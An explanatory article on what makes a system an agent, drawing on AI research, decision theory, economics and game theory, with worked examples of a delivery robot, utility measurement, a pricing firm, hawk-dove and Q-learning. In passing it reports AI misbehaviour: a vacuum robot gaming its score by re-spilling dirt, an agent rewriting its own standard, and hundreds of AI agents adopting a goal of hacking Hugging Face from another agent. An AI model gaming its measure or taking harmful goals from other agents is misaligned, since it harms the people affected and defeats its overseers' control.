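# What makes an AI system an agent: definitions from economics, game theory and AI

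## The working definition and its parts

In AI research, economics and philosophy, an agent is a system to which people ascribe agency, the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. The word comes from the Latin *agere*, to do. Writers in these fields apply it to human beings, animals, companies, chess programs and, under the broadest definitions, thermostats. Since about 2023, software sellers have also used the word for a language model (a neural network that predicts text) running in a loop with instructions, a memory and tools such as a web browser, so that it can carry out a task over many steps. Writers disagree about what a system must contain, or be able to do, to count as an agent.

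Under a common working definition, a system has agency when it perceives its surroundings, models how they work, and plans and acts toward goals set by a reward or loss function.

Carlsmith's definition of "agentic planning" in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is close to the working definition: making plans and carrying them out in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise defines an AI agent by its ability to plan toward goals and adapt over many uncertain steps, with little or no human oversight. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* does not require planning; it defines an AI agent as a system that perceives its environment and acts on it with some autonomy to reach specific goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) requires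 only goals, beliefs, and behaviour that fits the two. None of these four definitions mentions reward or loss functions, and Carlsmith says that his planners need no explicitly represented objective function. The clause about where goals come from is therefore the part of the working definition that these sources share least.

Sources also disagree about how simple a system can be and still count as an agent. Poole and Mackworth, in the textbook section *Agents Situated in Environments*, count a thermostat as an agent because it senses the room, switches the heater, and has its designer's preference for a pleasant temperature built in. Carlsmith excludes thermostats because nothing in them comes close to planning with a model. Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, list seven capacities that a system may have to different degrees, without drawing a single line: representation,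 goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room ranks low on these capacities overall, but they see little reason not to call it an agent. The working definition does not include learning or autonomy as separate parts.

### What each part means

Perceptual input is whatever information reaches the system from outside, such as a camera image, a list of prices or the text of a web page. It is usually incomplete. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes an agent that cannot see the true state of the world and receives only noisy, lossy observations of it.

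A world model is a representation that predicts what will follow from each possible action. Levine's version describes which observations each state of the world tends to produce and how each action changes the state. He distinguishes this model from the agent's belief, which assigns probabilities to the states the world might be in right now and shifts with every new observation. For example, a model of how streets and traffic work in general is separate from a guess about the state of one street this morning.

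Actions are the ways a system can change what happens. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) call the range of these actions the system's affordances. They give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be highly intelligent but has no affordances. This part of the definition excludes many AI systems. Chai and Railton point out that people don't usually call an image classifier an agent, because it only predicts and categorises.

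A goal is an outcome that the system's behaviour works toward, or a ranking of outcomes from better to worse. A utility function expresses that ranking in numbers, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Goals and beliefs can go wrong separately. In Levine's example, a drone can carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal, but the pizza drone is also dangerous if its map mislabels a highway as the customer's address.

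Planning means choosing an action by comparing the predicted results of several courses of action. It is easy to confuse with having a policy, which is any rule that turns what a system has observed into an action. Everything that reacts to its surroundings has a policy in this sense, but planning is only one way of producing the action. Bengio and colleagues contrast a chess program that searches a tree of possible continuations with a neural network that proposes a move at once. They call the second case implicit planning, which is a very loose use of the word "planning".

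### Reward functions and loss functions

A reward function assigns a number to a system's action or to the resulting state of its surroundings, for example plus one for a won game and minus one for a lost one. Nobody has to know the right move beforehand. The system's actions also affect which situations it meets next, so an action that scores poorly now can lead to a better score later.

A loss function scores outputs against data. Levine describes how this works in the first stage of training a language model. The model takes a stretch of human writing and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the one that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.69, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine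 its behaviour, to reduce the average loss. The text already exists, so the model's predictions don't affect it.

A reward depends on what an action brings about, while a loss depends on how well an output matches a stored answer. Training raises rewards and lowers losses, but that difference is only a convention, since changing the sign of a loss gives a score to raise.

"Reward or loss function" therefore covers two different things. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) contrasts the classical agent, which maximises utility over time, with language models trained to minimise a loss on huge datasets, and treats a chatbot's answers as pattern matching rather than reasoning toward an outside goal. This description fits a model that has completed only its first stage of training better than it fits the products people now use. Levine lists later stages, including training on human preferences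 and reinforcement learning (training by reward) on mathematics and coding problems. A current language-model agent has usually been trained with both a loss and a reward. Users are a third source of goals, which they often state in ordinary language, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. It is disputed whether the system ends up pursuing the objective it was trained on.

### A delivery robot

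Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel across town. Its reward function gives 10 for the delivery and subtracts 1 for every minute on the road. The short route takes 4 minutes if the street is clear and 12 if roadworks block it. The long route always takes 7 minutes. The robot's initial belief is that the chance of a blockage is 0.3.

The short route is worth 10 − 4 = 6 on a clear day and 10 − 12 = −2 on a blocked one. Weighting these values by their probabilities gives 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × (−2) = 3.6. The long route is worth 10 − 7 = 3, so the robot picks the short one.

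The camera then shows what look like barriers. Suppose such an image is 3.5 times as likely when the street is blocked as when it is clear. Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies the odds of a blockage by 3.5, from 3:7 to 3:2, so the probability rises from 0.3 to 0.6. The short route is now worth 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × (−2) = 1.2, and the robot switches to the long one.

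| Route | Street clear | Street blocked | Average, chance of blockage 0.3 | Average, chance of blockage 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 | −2 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Long | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The image is the perceptual input, and it changes only the belief. The travel times and the link between barriers and blockages belong to the world model. If the robot's map wrongly listed the long route as 5 minutes, the robot would value that route at 5, take it from the start, and collect only 3. Its results would be worse even though its goal had not changed.

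The reward function supplies the goal. If it instead gave 10 for arriving within 8 minutes and 0 otherwise, the expected reward before any image comes in would be 7 for the short route and 10 for the long one. The robot would then take the long route, even though its model and belief had not changed.

Planning is comparing 3.6 with 3, and later 1.2 with 3. Driving is the action. The policy is the whole rule, which is to take the short route when the chance of a blockage is below 0.375 and the long route when it is above. At 0.375 the two routes are worth the same. An engineer could work this out in advance and give the robot a simpler instruction, "If there are barriers in the image, take the long route; otherwise, take the short route." The robot would make the same trips on this job, but the engineer would have done all the planning.

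This robot could also use a loss function. Its developers might train the part that recognises barriers on old photographs, each labelled "blocked" or "clear", and score its guesses against the labels. That score doesn't include parcels or minutes.

### Three cases that seem easy

A firm seeking profit tracks prices and sales, forecasts what customers will pay, and changes its products to earn more. A hunting predator spots an animal, anticipates where it will run, and cuts it off. A chess player trying to win studies the board, works out the likely replies to each move, and picks the most promising move.

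These look like easy cases because anyone can name the goal in a word (profit, food, victory) and watch the behaviour adjust to obstacles. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) requires no more than that for agency. A chess program qualifies if it reliably moves toward checkmate whatever the opponent does, whether or not it "wants" to win. The working definition requires a good deal more, and the extra requirements are harder to check from outside. Carlsmith accepts MuZero, a game-playing program that learns a model of the game and plans with it, but he finds it unclear how much modelling and planning lies behind many animal behaviours. A wolf's goals are also harder to check than MuZero's because nobody wrote a reward function for the wolf.

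### Two meanings of "agent"

In law and in much of economics, an agent is someone who acts for somebody else, the principal. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) takes the legal definition from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of American common law. Under that definition, an agency relationship arises when the principal agrees that the agent shall act "on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's ..." and the agent consents. The relationship is fiduciary, meaning that the agent must act only for the principal's benefit (*AI Agents and the Law*, 2025). Economists use the word more loosely, for all sorts of delegation. For example, they commonly treat company directors as agents of the shareholders, although Kolt notes that the Restatement does not.

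An agent in the goal-pursuing sense, such as a wolf, need not represent anyone. The delivery robot does work for its owner but is not the owner's agent in law. Under the Restatement, a computer program cannot "at present" be a legal agent and is only an instrument of the people who use it. According to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025), computer scientists think of agents as tools that extend what people can do, whereas a legal agent extends the principal's legal personality.

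*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) separates the ability to act from the authority to act for engineering reasons. Its working definition of an agent has four components: a goal, a generator of courses of action, a memory, and an interface to the environment. Foster deliberately omits authority because it belongs to the relationship between the agent and its principal. For example, a program may be able to delete a database without being authorised to do so.

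### What depends on the definition

Carlsmith's argument that advanced AI systems may seek power applies only to systems that plan toward objectives. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without being an agent, but this is a safety measure only if someone can tell whether an agent has formed inside it. Kolt imagines a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform, and asks what the instruction authorises and who is liable for any harm. Levine reports a real case from July 2026, in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, after getting that goal from another AI agent.

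Four questions divide the main accounts of agency:

1. Must an agent itself plan? The robot with the engineer's instruction makes the same trips as the robot that compares routes, and a firm or a predator may likewise owe its success to habits that competition or natural selection has preserved.
2. Does success require a world model? A fixed rule is enough for one town with two routes. It is much less clear that a system could succeed at many goals, in changing conditions, without something that predicts the results of its actions.
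3. Is the training objective the system's goal? Developers can reward fast deliveries and still get a robot that pursues something else, which merely happened to go along with fast deliveries during training.
4. Which part of a language-model system is the agent? It could be the model alone, the model together with its instructions, memory and tools, or a larger arrangement in which several models hand tasks to one another.

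## The account in economics and game theory: an agent chooses consistently

In standard economic theory, something is an agent if a single ranking of outcomes could explain all its choices, whatever produced them. The delivery robot that compares routes and the one that follows the engineer's instruction make the same trips, so the theory gives no reason to call only the first an agent.

There is a good case for defining agents this way, because a system's choices are easier to observe than its plans. For a wolf or a company, it isn't even clear where to look for a plan. The same test also applies to shoppers, firms, animals and programs, which may have nothing in common internally. Consistency is a more demanding condition than it sounds. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone who chooses consistently among gambles behaves as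 if they gave every outcome a number and picked the gamble with the highest average, weighted by probability.

### Four axioms and a theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries, meaning options that lead to known outcomes with known probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) lists four axioms for an agent's preferences among them:

- **Completeness:** given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
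- **Transitivity:** if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** if the agent likes B at least as much as A, it still does when someone mixes each of them with the same third option in the same proportions.

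An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Expected utility is the same probability-weighted average that the delivery robot calculated for its routes, with utilities in place of rewards. The function is unique except for its zero point and unit, so multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, doesn't change the agent's preferences.

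The theorem also gives a way to measure utility. Suppose a job applicant prefers a permanent post (A) to a one-year contract (B), and the contract to no job (C). An economist sets u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. These values are arbitrary, like the fixed points on a thermometer. The economist then offers her a choice between B and a gamble between A and C, and varies the odds until she no longer minds which she gets. If that happens when the chance of A is 0.6, then u(B) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. If the economist had set u(A) = 30 and u(C) = 20 instead, u(B) would be 26.

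The economist can use this one number to predict the applicant's choice between any two of the infinitely many lotteries over these three outcomes. For example, an even chance of the contract or nothing is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A one-in-four chance of the permanent post, and otherwise nothing, is worth 0.25, so she should prefer the gamble on the contract. The 0.6 doesn't measure how happy the contract would make her, and comparing it with another applicant's 0.6 would be meaningless without further assumptions.

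The usual argument for obeying the transitivity axiom is the money pump. Suppose a collector likes painting B at least as much as painting A, and C at least as much as B, but strictly prefers A to C. She owns A. A dealer swaps it for B, then swaps B for C, and then offers her A back for C plus a dollar. She agrees to every trade and ends up with A again and one dollar less. Completeness is harder to defend, because a reasonable person might have no view on whether it is better for two more people to learn to read or for two more people to reach the age of sixty.

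People rarely know the exact probabilities of outcomes outside casinos. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed that an agent's choices can reveal its beliefs as well as its desires. Someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails, for example, presumably thinks heads is more likely. If an agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, they determine both a single probability function and a utility function, so an observer can infer both without looking inside the agent. But the axioms require the agent to have preferences even about impossible options, such as a walk that leaves it soaked whether or not it rains. A rival theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoids those options, but the agent's preferences then no longer determine a single probability function. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the same preferences can fit two probability functions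 that disagree about which of two events is more likely.

### Preferences revealed by purchases

Economists rarely hear people's preferences over lotteries directly, but they can observe what people buy. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed inferring preferences from purchases, an approach now known as revealed preference. In its strict form, preferring one thing to another just means choosing it over the other, or being disposed to. Completeness then follows automatically, since a shopper has to choose something.

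Most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. This matters for agency because any system that chooses consistently has preferences if they are just patterns of choice. If they are judgements, consistent choice is only evidence of them, since a very simple machine might choose just as consistently without judging anything.

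The strict form has the advantage of an exact test, which the economist Sydney Afriat worked out in 1967. Suppose a shopper buys apples and pears on two days and always prefers more fruit to less.

| | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Basket bought | Cost | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 1 apple, 2 pears | $5 | $4 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 2 apples, 1 pear | $5 | $4 |

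On Monday she could have bought Tuesday's basket and spent the remaining dollar on another apple. She didn't, so Monday's basket must have the higher utility. On Tuesday she could have bought Monday's basket and an extra pear, so Tuesday's basket must have the higher utility. No utility function can satisfy both conditions. If she had bought the two baskets on the opposite days, each would have cost $4 on the day she bought it, while the other cost $5, and her choices would not have conflicted.

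Afriat's theorem extends this to any finite number of purchases. A shopper's record fits some utility function that rises with every good if and only if it contains no such circle, however many baskets the circle includes. Equivalently, each basket can be given a utility U and each day a positive number λ so that, for any two days in either order, the second day's U is at most the first day's U plus the first day's λ times the extra amount the second basket would cost at the first day's prices. In the example, the extra amount is 4 − 5 = −1 in either order, so Tuesday's U would have to be both lower and higher than Monday's, which is impossible.

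Passing the test means little unless the shopper had a real opportunity to contradict herself. A single purchase always passes, and so does a shopper who gets richer so quickly that she could never have afforded a later basket on an earlier day.

### A firm that maximises profit

Economists usually assume that a firm ranks outcomes by profit, which is a simpler ranking than a shopper's. Suppose a firm is the only seller of a product. At a price of p, customers buy 100 − p units, and each unit costs 20 to make, so profit is (p − 20)(100 − p). Profit is zero at prices of 20 and 100 and highest halfway between them, at 60. At that price the firm sells 40 units and earns 40 on each, for a profit of 1,600. If demand falls to 80 − p, the best price drops to 50, and the firm earns 30 × 30 = 900, compared with 800 if it had kept the price at 60.

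An economist who knows the demand and the costs can predict this price cut without meeting the managers. But managers probably don't work this way. In *Market Competition and Selection*, Blume and Easley (2007) describe as extreme the usual assumption that firms maximise profit with full knowledge of their technology and prices.

Milton Friedman gave the best-known defence of such assumptions in 1953. He argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by how realistic its assumptions are. His example was an expert billiard player, who shoots as if he knew the formulas for the balls' paths and could solve them instantly. Nobody thinks he does this, but he wouldn't be an expert if he couldn't get roughly the same result some other way. Friedman argued that firms likewise behave as if they knew their cost and demand curves, because a firm that strayed far from the most profitable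 course would lose money and eventually close. *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, a collection of studies that shares its title with Friedman's essay, describes the essay as still the most cited and most controversial writing on method in twentieth-century economics.

The pricing example shows how a firm could find the most profitable price without the formula. After demand falls, a firm still charging 60 tries 59, and its profit rises from 800 to 819. It keeps cutting the price by 1 until it reaches 49, where profit falls from 900 to 899, so it goes back to 50.

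Friedman's "as if" argument justifies predicting a firm's prices with a maximising model, but it doesn't by itself show that the firm is an agent. He applied the same reasoning to the leaves of a tree, which are positioned as if each leaf were seeking as much sunlight as it could get. He didn't believe that leaves seek anything, and he preferred the explanation that they grow where there is light. Successful prediction shows that the firm is an agent only if leaves are agents too, or if predictive success is all there is to agency. The philosopher Daniel Dennett later defended a view close to this last one for beliefs and desires.

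Three years before Friedman's essay, Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, explained how order could arise without calculation. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long only the travellers on that road are still driving, and an onlooker might credit them with foresight. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the traffic shifts there, even though no driver has changed course.

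Alchian thought that much of business works this way. Suppose wages rise and no employer changes the size of his workforce. Firms that already use little labour relative to their capital now have a cost advantage, so more of them survive. The average firm then uses less labour, as the textbook predicts. As Alchian put it, motivation and foresight are sufficient for such a result but not necessary.

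Alchian was more cautious than Friedman about which firms survive. A firm needs a positive profit to stay in business, not the largest possible one. In the first market above, every price between 20 and 100 brings some profit. If the firm also has fixed costs of 1,500, such as rent, it can survive at any price from 50 to 70. Higher costs or better rivals narrow that range, but not necessarily to 60. Some survivors are lucky. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins all day, and each pair stops when the player who took the early lead is level with the other again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. So a firm's survival for a hundred years is weak evidence of good management unless one knows how many firms started out.

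Alchian accepted that people in business have purposes. They copy successful rivals, which is how a mark-up becomes standard, and they experiment. He compared the experimenter to a near-sighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of its own rock but may never reach the top of the mound. The price-cutting firm found 50 because its profit curve has only one peak and demand did not change while the firm searched.

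### Whether a firm has aims

Friedman and Alchian both write about the firm as a single thing that sets a price. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, reject this view and describe the firm as a legal fiction, a point where contracts among owners, managers, workers, lenders, suppliers and customers meet. What people call the firm's behaviour is the result of all these parties pursuing their own interests. A wheat price likewise results from many people buying and selling, and nobody attributes aims to the wheat market. "The firm is not an individual", they write, and they consider it seriously misleading to ask what its objective should be.

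Jensen and Meckling's "Theory of the Firm" keeps the assumption that everyone involved maximises utility. Its managers are agents in the sense that they act for a principal, the shareholders, who want different things. A manager who owns a quarter of the shares bears only a quarter of the cost of a lavish office but gets all the pleasure of it. The shareholders can pay for monitoring, and the manager can pay for guarantees of good conduct, but some loss remains. A company can therefore be worth less than it would be under a sole owner-manager, even though everyone in it is maximising utility.

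Gindis (2009) groups this view with theories that either deny that firms exist or reduce them to their parts. Someone who defines agents by their choices can accept everything Jensen and Meckling write about contracts and still call some firms agents. A person consists of cells, after all, and nobody takes that to show that people have no aims. What would rule a firm out is inconsistent choice, and groups are prone to it. Suppose three equal owners vote on what to do with their company:

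- Ana would most like to expand, then to hold steady, then to sell.
- Ben would most like to hold steady, then to sell, then to expand.
- Cleo would most like to sell, then to expand, then to hold steady.

Ana and Cleo outvote Ben to rank expanding above holding steady, Ana and Ben outvote Cleo to rank holding steady above selling, and Ben and Cleo outvote Ana to rank selling above expanding. Each owner's ranking is transitive, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so a dealer could take money from the company through repeated trades as easily as from the collector. If the owners let Ana decide alone, the cycle disappears. On this account, whether a firm is an agent depends on how it makes decisions, and some firms will qualify only some of the time.

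### Players, strategies and equilibrium

A firm with no rivals can treat its customers' demand as fixed. Once it has a competitor, its best price depends on the competitor's price, and vice versa. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations. A player is a person or thing with a choice that affects the outcome and a utility for each possible outcome. A strategy is a rule for what the player does in every situation that could arise. It is much the same as a policy, and it may involve chance, such as tossing a coin. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player could raise their own expected utility by switching strategies while the others keep theirs.

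In the hawk–dove game, two contestants want the same prize, worth 2. A hawk fights for it, while a dove puts on a display and retreats if the other attacks. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk takes the whole prize. When two doves meet, each gets it half the time. Two hawks also each win half the time, but the loser suffers an injury valued at −4, so a hawk's average payoff against another hawk is (2 − 4)/2 = −1.

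| Payoff to | When the other plays hawk | When the other plays dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −1 | 2 |
| Dove | 0 | 1 |

Suppose first that the players are two people who can reason about the game. Each does better by playing dove against a hawk and hawk against a dove, so there are two equilibria in which one player fights and the other gives way. In another equilibrium, both toss a fair coin to decide. Against a coin-tosser, hawk averages (−1 + 2)/2 = 0.5 and dove averages (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5, so neither player can gain by switching.

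The players' utilities don't determine which of these will happen. Two consistent players can both play hawk and get hurt because each expected the other to back down. To predict play, a game theorist needs to assume something about what the players expect of one another or how they adjust over time.

### Strategies that spread without a planner

Biologists use the same table for animals that don't reason about the game. In evolutionary game theory, each animal inherits its strategy, and the payoffs measure changes in its expected number of offspring, not its preferences. A strategy that does better than average becomes more common in the next generation.

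Let h be the share of hawks in a large population where animals meet at random. A hawk averages −1 × h + 2 × (1 − h) = 2 − 3h, and a dove averages 1 − h. When 40 percent are hawks, hawks average 0.8 and doves 0.6, so hawks spread. When 60 percent are hawks, hawks average 0.2 and doves 0.4, so the share of hawks shrinks. The two strategies do equally well at h = 0.5, so the population settles there. In general, the stable share of hawks is the value of the prize divided by the loss from an injury, as long as that loss is greater than the value of the prize.

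This is the same one-half that the two coin-tossing players reach, although no animal has compared two actions. The comparison happens over generations, through differences in how many young survive. Real firms, animals and players may act by calculation, habit or both, and the economic account applies equally well in each case.

The result also shows how easily an observer can pick the wrong agent. At h = 0.5, the average payoff in the population is 0.5. If all the animals were doves, it would be 1, but a lone hawk among doves would get 2 from every contest, so its descendants would spread. Anyone who modelled the whole population as one agent trying to leave as many offspring as possible would wrongly predict that all the animals would be doves.

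### Whether any behaviour fits

Critics object that defining agency as consistency excludes nothing, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Grace (2021) gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. If its utility function is 1 when it does exactly what it in fact does and 0 otherwise, every twitch is optimal. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the general point that any history of behaviour is compatible with coherence, since the agent could rank that history above all others.

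The AI researcher Rohin Shah raised this objection to the idea that advanced AI systems will pursue goals simply because capable systems choose coherently. *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarises his argument: all behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed. The comment accepts the argument as technically sound but says it overlooks an important connection between coherence and goals.

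An even simpler function gives every outcome a utility, or reward, of 0, which makes anything a system does optimal. Indifference to everything satisfies all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Savage excluded it with an extra axiom, that the agent must prefer at least one option to another, and Afriat's theorem excludes it by assuming that shoppers prefer more goods to fewer. These conditions don't exclude the twitching creature, because its made-up utility function ranks one history above the rest.

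The better reply is to decide what counts as an outcome before watching the behaviour. When the outcomes were baskets of fruit, the shopper failed the test. People can also fail when the outcomes are sums of money. The economist Maurice Allais showed this in the 1950s with pairs of lotteries like these, in which someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
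|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L2 to L1 and L3 to L4, but no utility function for money allows both preferences. L1 and L2 give the same prize on tickets 35 to 100, so those tickets cancel, and preferring L2 means that 0.34 × u($2,400) is greater than 0.01 × u($0) + 0.33 × u($2,500). The same tickets cancel for L3 and L4, and preferring L3 means that 0.34 × u($2,400) is less than that sum.

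These people's choices can be reconciled with the theory by describing the outcomes in more detail. Someone who turns down a certain $2,400 and then wins nothing will feel regret, so winning nothing in L1 is arguably a different outcome from winning nothing in L3. This may well describe how they feel, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that every violation of the theory can be explained away like this. For example, the collector who keeps buying back her own painting might simply enjoy trading.

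Decision theorists respond in two ways. Some restrict the descriptions, either by requiring them to be simple and fit the agent's other behaviour, or by allowing only differences that someone could reasonably care about. Others accept that the theory fits everyone and use it to organise what they know about a person's beliefs and desires. The second approach doesn't help define agency, because we can't use a theory to distinguish the twitching creature from a wolf if it fits both equally well.

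Consistency therefore has to be judged relative to a list of outcomes, which somebody has to supply because the choices alone don't determine it. A biologist might list offspring or food, and an accountant would list profit. With profit as the outcome, the pricing model could turn out to be wrong. If the firm responded to the fall in demand by raising its price from 60 to 70, it would earn 500 when it could have earned 900. An economist who had committed to profit as the outcome would then have to give up either the model or the claim that this firm maximises profit.

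## The AI account: an agent maximises a given reward

In AI research, a designer usually supplies the list of outcomes before the system acts. The designer writes a rule that scores what happens, then builds or trains a system to choose actions that score well. Economists work in the opposite direction, inferring a utility function from choices.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* is the field's standard textbook. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators, such as motors or a screen. A pocket calculator is an agent by this definition, since it displays "4" after receiving "2 + 2 =". Russell and Norvig accept this, though they think calling a calculator an agent does little to explain how it works. They intend the concept as a tool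 for analysing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

They put more weight on what makes an agent rational. A performance measure scores the sequence of states that the environment goes through. A rational agent picks the action with the highest expected score, given what it knows and has perceived so far. The measure has to score the environment because an agent that graded itself could succeed by deluding itself. Designers can easily choose the wrong measure. If a robot vacuum cleaner is scored on how much dirt it picks up in a shift, it can do best by cleaning the floor, tipping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. Awarding a point for each clean square at each moment works better.

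### From reflexes to utilities

The textbook's simplest design is the reflex agent, which reacts only to what it perceives now. One example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, with the rule "if this square is dirty, suck; otherwise, move to the other one". Russell and Norvig claim that this machine is rational if it earns a point per clean square per step over 1,000 steps, even though it doesn't represent the score. If it loses a point for each move, the same behaviour is irrational, because the machine keeps moving back and forth after both squares are clean. Rationality depends on how well the rule suits the environment and the performance measure, and it doesn't require a plan.

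Reflexes fail when the sensors leave out something important. Without a location sensor, a vacuum cleaner that always moves left from a clean square may push against the left-hand wall forever. A self-driving taxi may need the previous camera frame to tell brake lights from tail lights. A model-based reflex agent therefore keeps an estimate of the parts of the world it can't currently see. It updates this estimate with a world model, which Russell and Norvig divide into a transition model (how the world changes) and a sensor model (how the state of the world affects sensor readings). The agent still chooses its actions by fixed rules and doesn't plan ahead.

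Which way a taxi should turn at a junction depends on the passenger's destination as well as the traffic. A goal-based agent predicts where each turn leads and chooses one that gets it to the destination. If the destination changes, only its goal has to change, while a reflex taxi would need new rules for every junction. A utility-based agent also ranks the ways of getting there, so it can trade speed against safety, or a likely small success against an unlikely large one.

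| Type of agent | How it chooses an action | World model | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple reflex | Applies a rule to what it perceives now | No | No |
| Model-based reflex | Applies a rule to its estimate of the current state | Yes | No |
| Goal-based | Looks for actions that it predicts will reach the goal | Yes | Yes |
| Utility-based | Takes the action with the highest expected utility | Usually | Usually |

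Any of these agents can also learn. In Russell and Norvig's design, a component called the critic compares results with a fixed standard, and another component adjusts the agent accordingly. The standard has to stay outside the agent's control, or the agent could rewrite it to suit its own behaviour. A taxi that shakes up its passengers gets no tips, but it can learn from this only if the standard counts a lost tip as bad. The reward is the part of the incoming information that the standard counts as good or bad.

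### The robot's problem as a Markov decision process

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Researchers usually describe its task as a Markov decision process. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) lists the components of this process as a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition function, a discount factor and a starting state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

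The delivery robot's problem becomes a good example if the robot has one more choice. Suppose the first part of the short route, from the depot to a corner, takes 2 minutes. The street ahead then takes 2 more minutes if it is clear and 10 if roadworks block it, so the totals are still 4 and 12. At the corner the robot can see whether the street is blocked, and it can turn into a side street that takes 6 minutes. The long route from the depot still takes 7 minutes, and the chance of a blockage is 0.3. The robot gets 10 for the delivery and loses 1 per minute.

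The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, gives the value of each state when the robot makes the best choices from there on:

V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

- **s** is the current state, and **a** is an action available in it.
- **V(s)** is the value of the state, meaning the highest total reward the robot can expect from there on.
- **R(s, a)** is the immediate reward the robot can expect for taking action a in state s.
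- **P(s′ | s, a)** is the probability that this action leads to the next state s′. Together, these probabilities form the transition model.
- **Σ** adds up the results over every possible next state.
- **γ** is the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. At 0.9, a reward of 10 one step later counts as 9. The robot can use 1 because every trip ends.
- **max over a** means taking the largest result that any action gives.

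The value of a state depends on the values of the states that can follow it, so the easiest way to solve this problem is to start at the end. Once the robot has delivered the parcel, there is no more reward, so the value is 0. At the corner with a clear street, driving ahead gives −2 + 10 = 8 and the side street gives −6 + 10 = 4, so the value is 8. With a blocked street, driving ahead gives −10 + 10 = 0 and the side street gives 4, so the value is 4. At the depot, the short route gives −2 + 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.8, and the long one gives −7 + 10 = 3. The robot should therefore take the short route, then drive ahead at the corner if the street is clear and take the side street if it is blocked.

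### Two robots that make the same trips

A robot that does this calculation uses a model-based method, because it plans with a transition model.

A second robot could learn the same behaviour with a model-free method called Q-learning. It stores a number Q(s, a) for each action in each state, all of them 0 at first. After each action it moves the stored number part of the way toward what it has just experienced:

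new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [ r + γ × (highest Q in the next state) − old Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward it received, and α is the step size, say 0.5. On its first trip, the robot happens to try the short route and finds a clear street. The number for "short route at the depot" becomes 0 + 0.5 × (−2 + 0 − 0) = −1, and the number for "ahead at the clear corner" becomes 0 + 0.5 × (8 − 0) = 4. On an identical second trip, the corner already has a 4 attached to it, so the number for the short route rises to −1 + 0.5 × (−2 + 4 + 1) = 0.5. The robot hasn't predicted anything about the street. If it keeps trying every action and gradually reduces the step size in a suitable way, its numbers settle on the values that the first robot calculated:

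| Where the robot is | Action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Depot | Short route | 4.8 |
| Depot | Long route | 3 |
| Corner, street clear | Ahead | 8 |
| Corner, street clear | Side street | 4 |
| Corner, street blocked | Ahead | 0 |
| Corner, street blocked | Side street | 4 |

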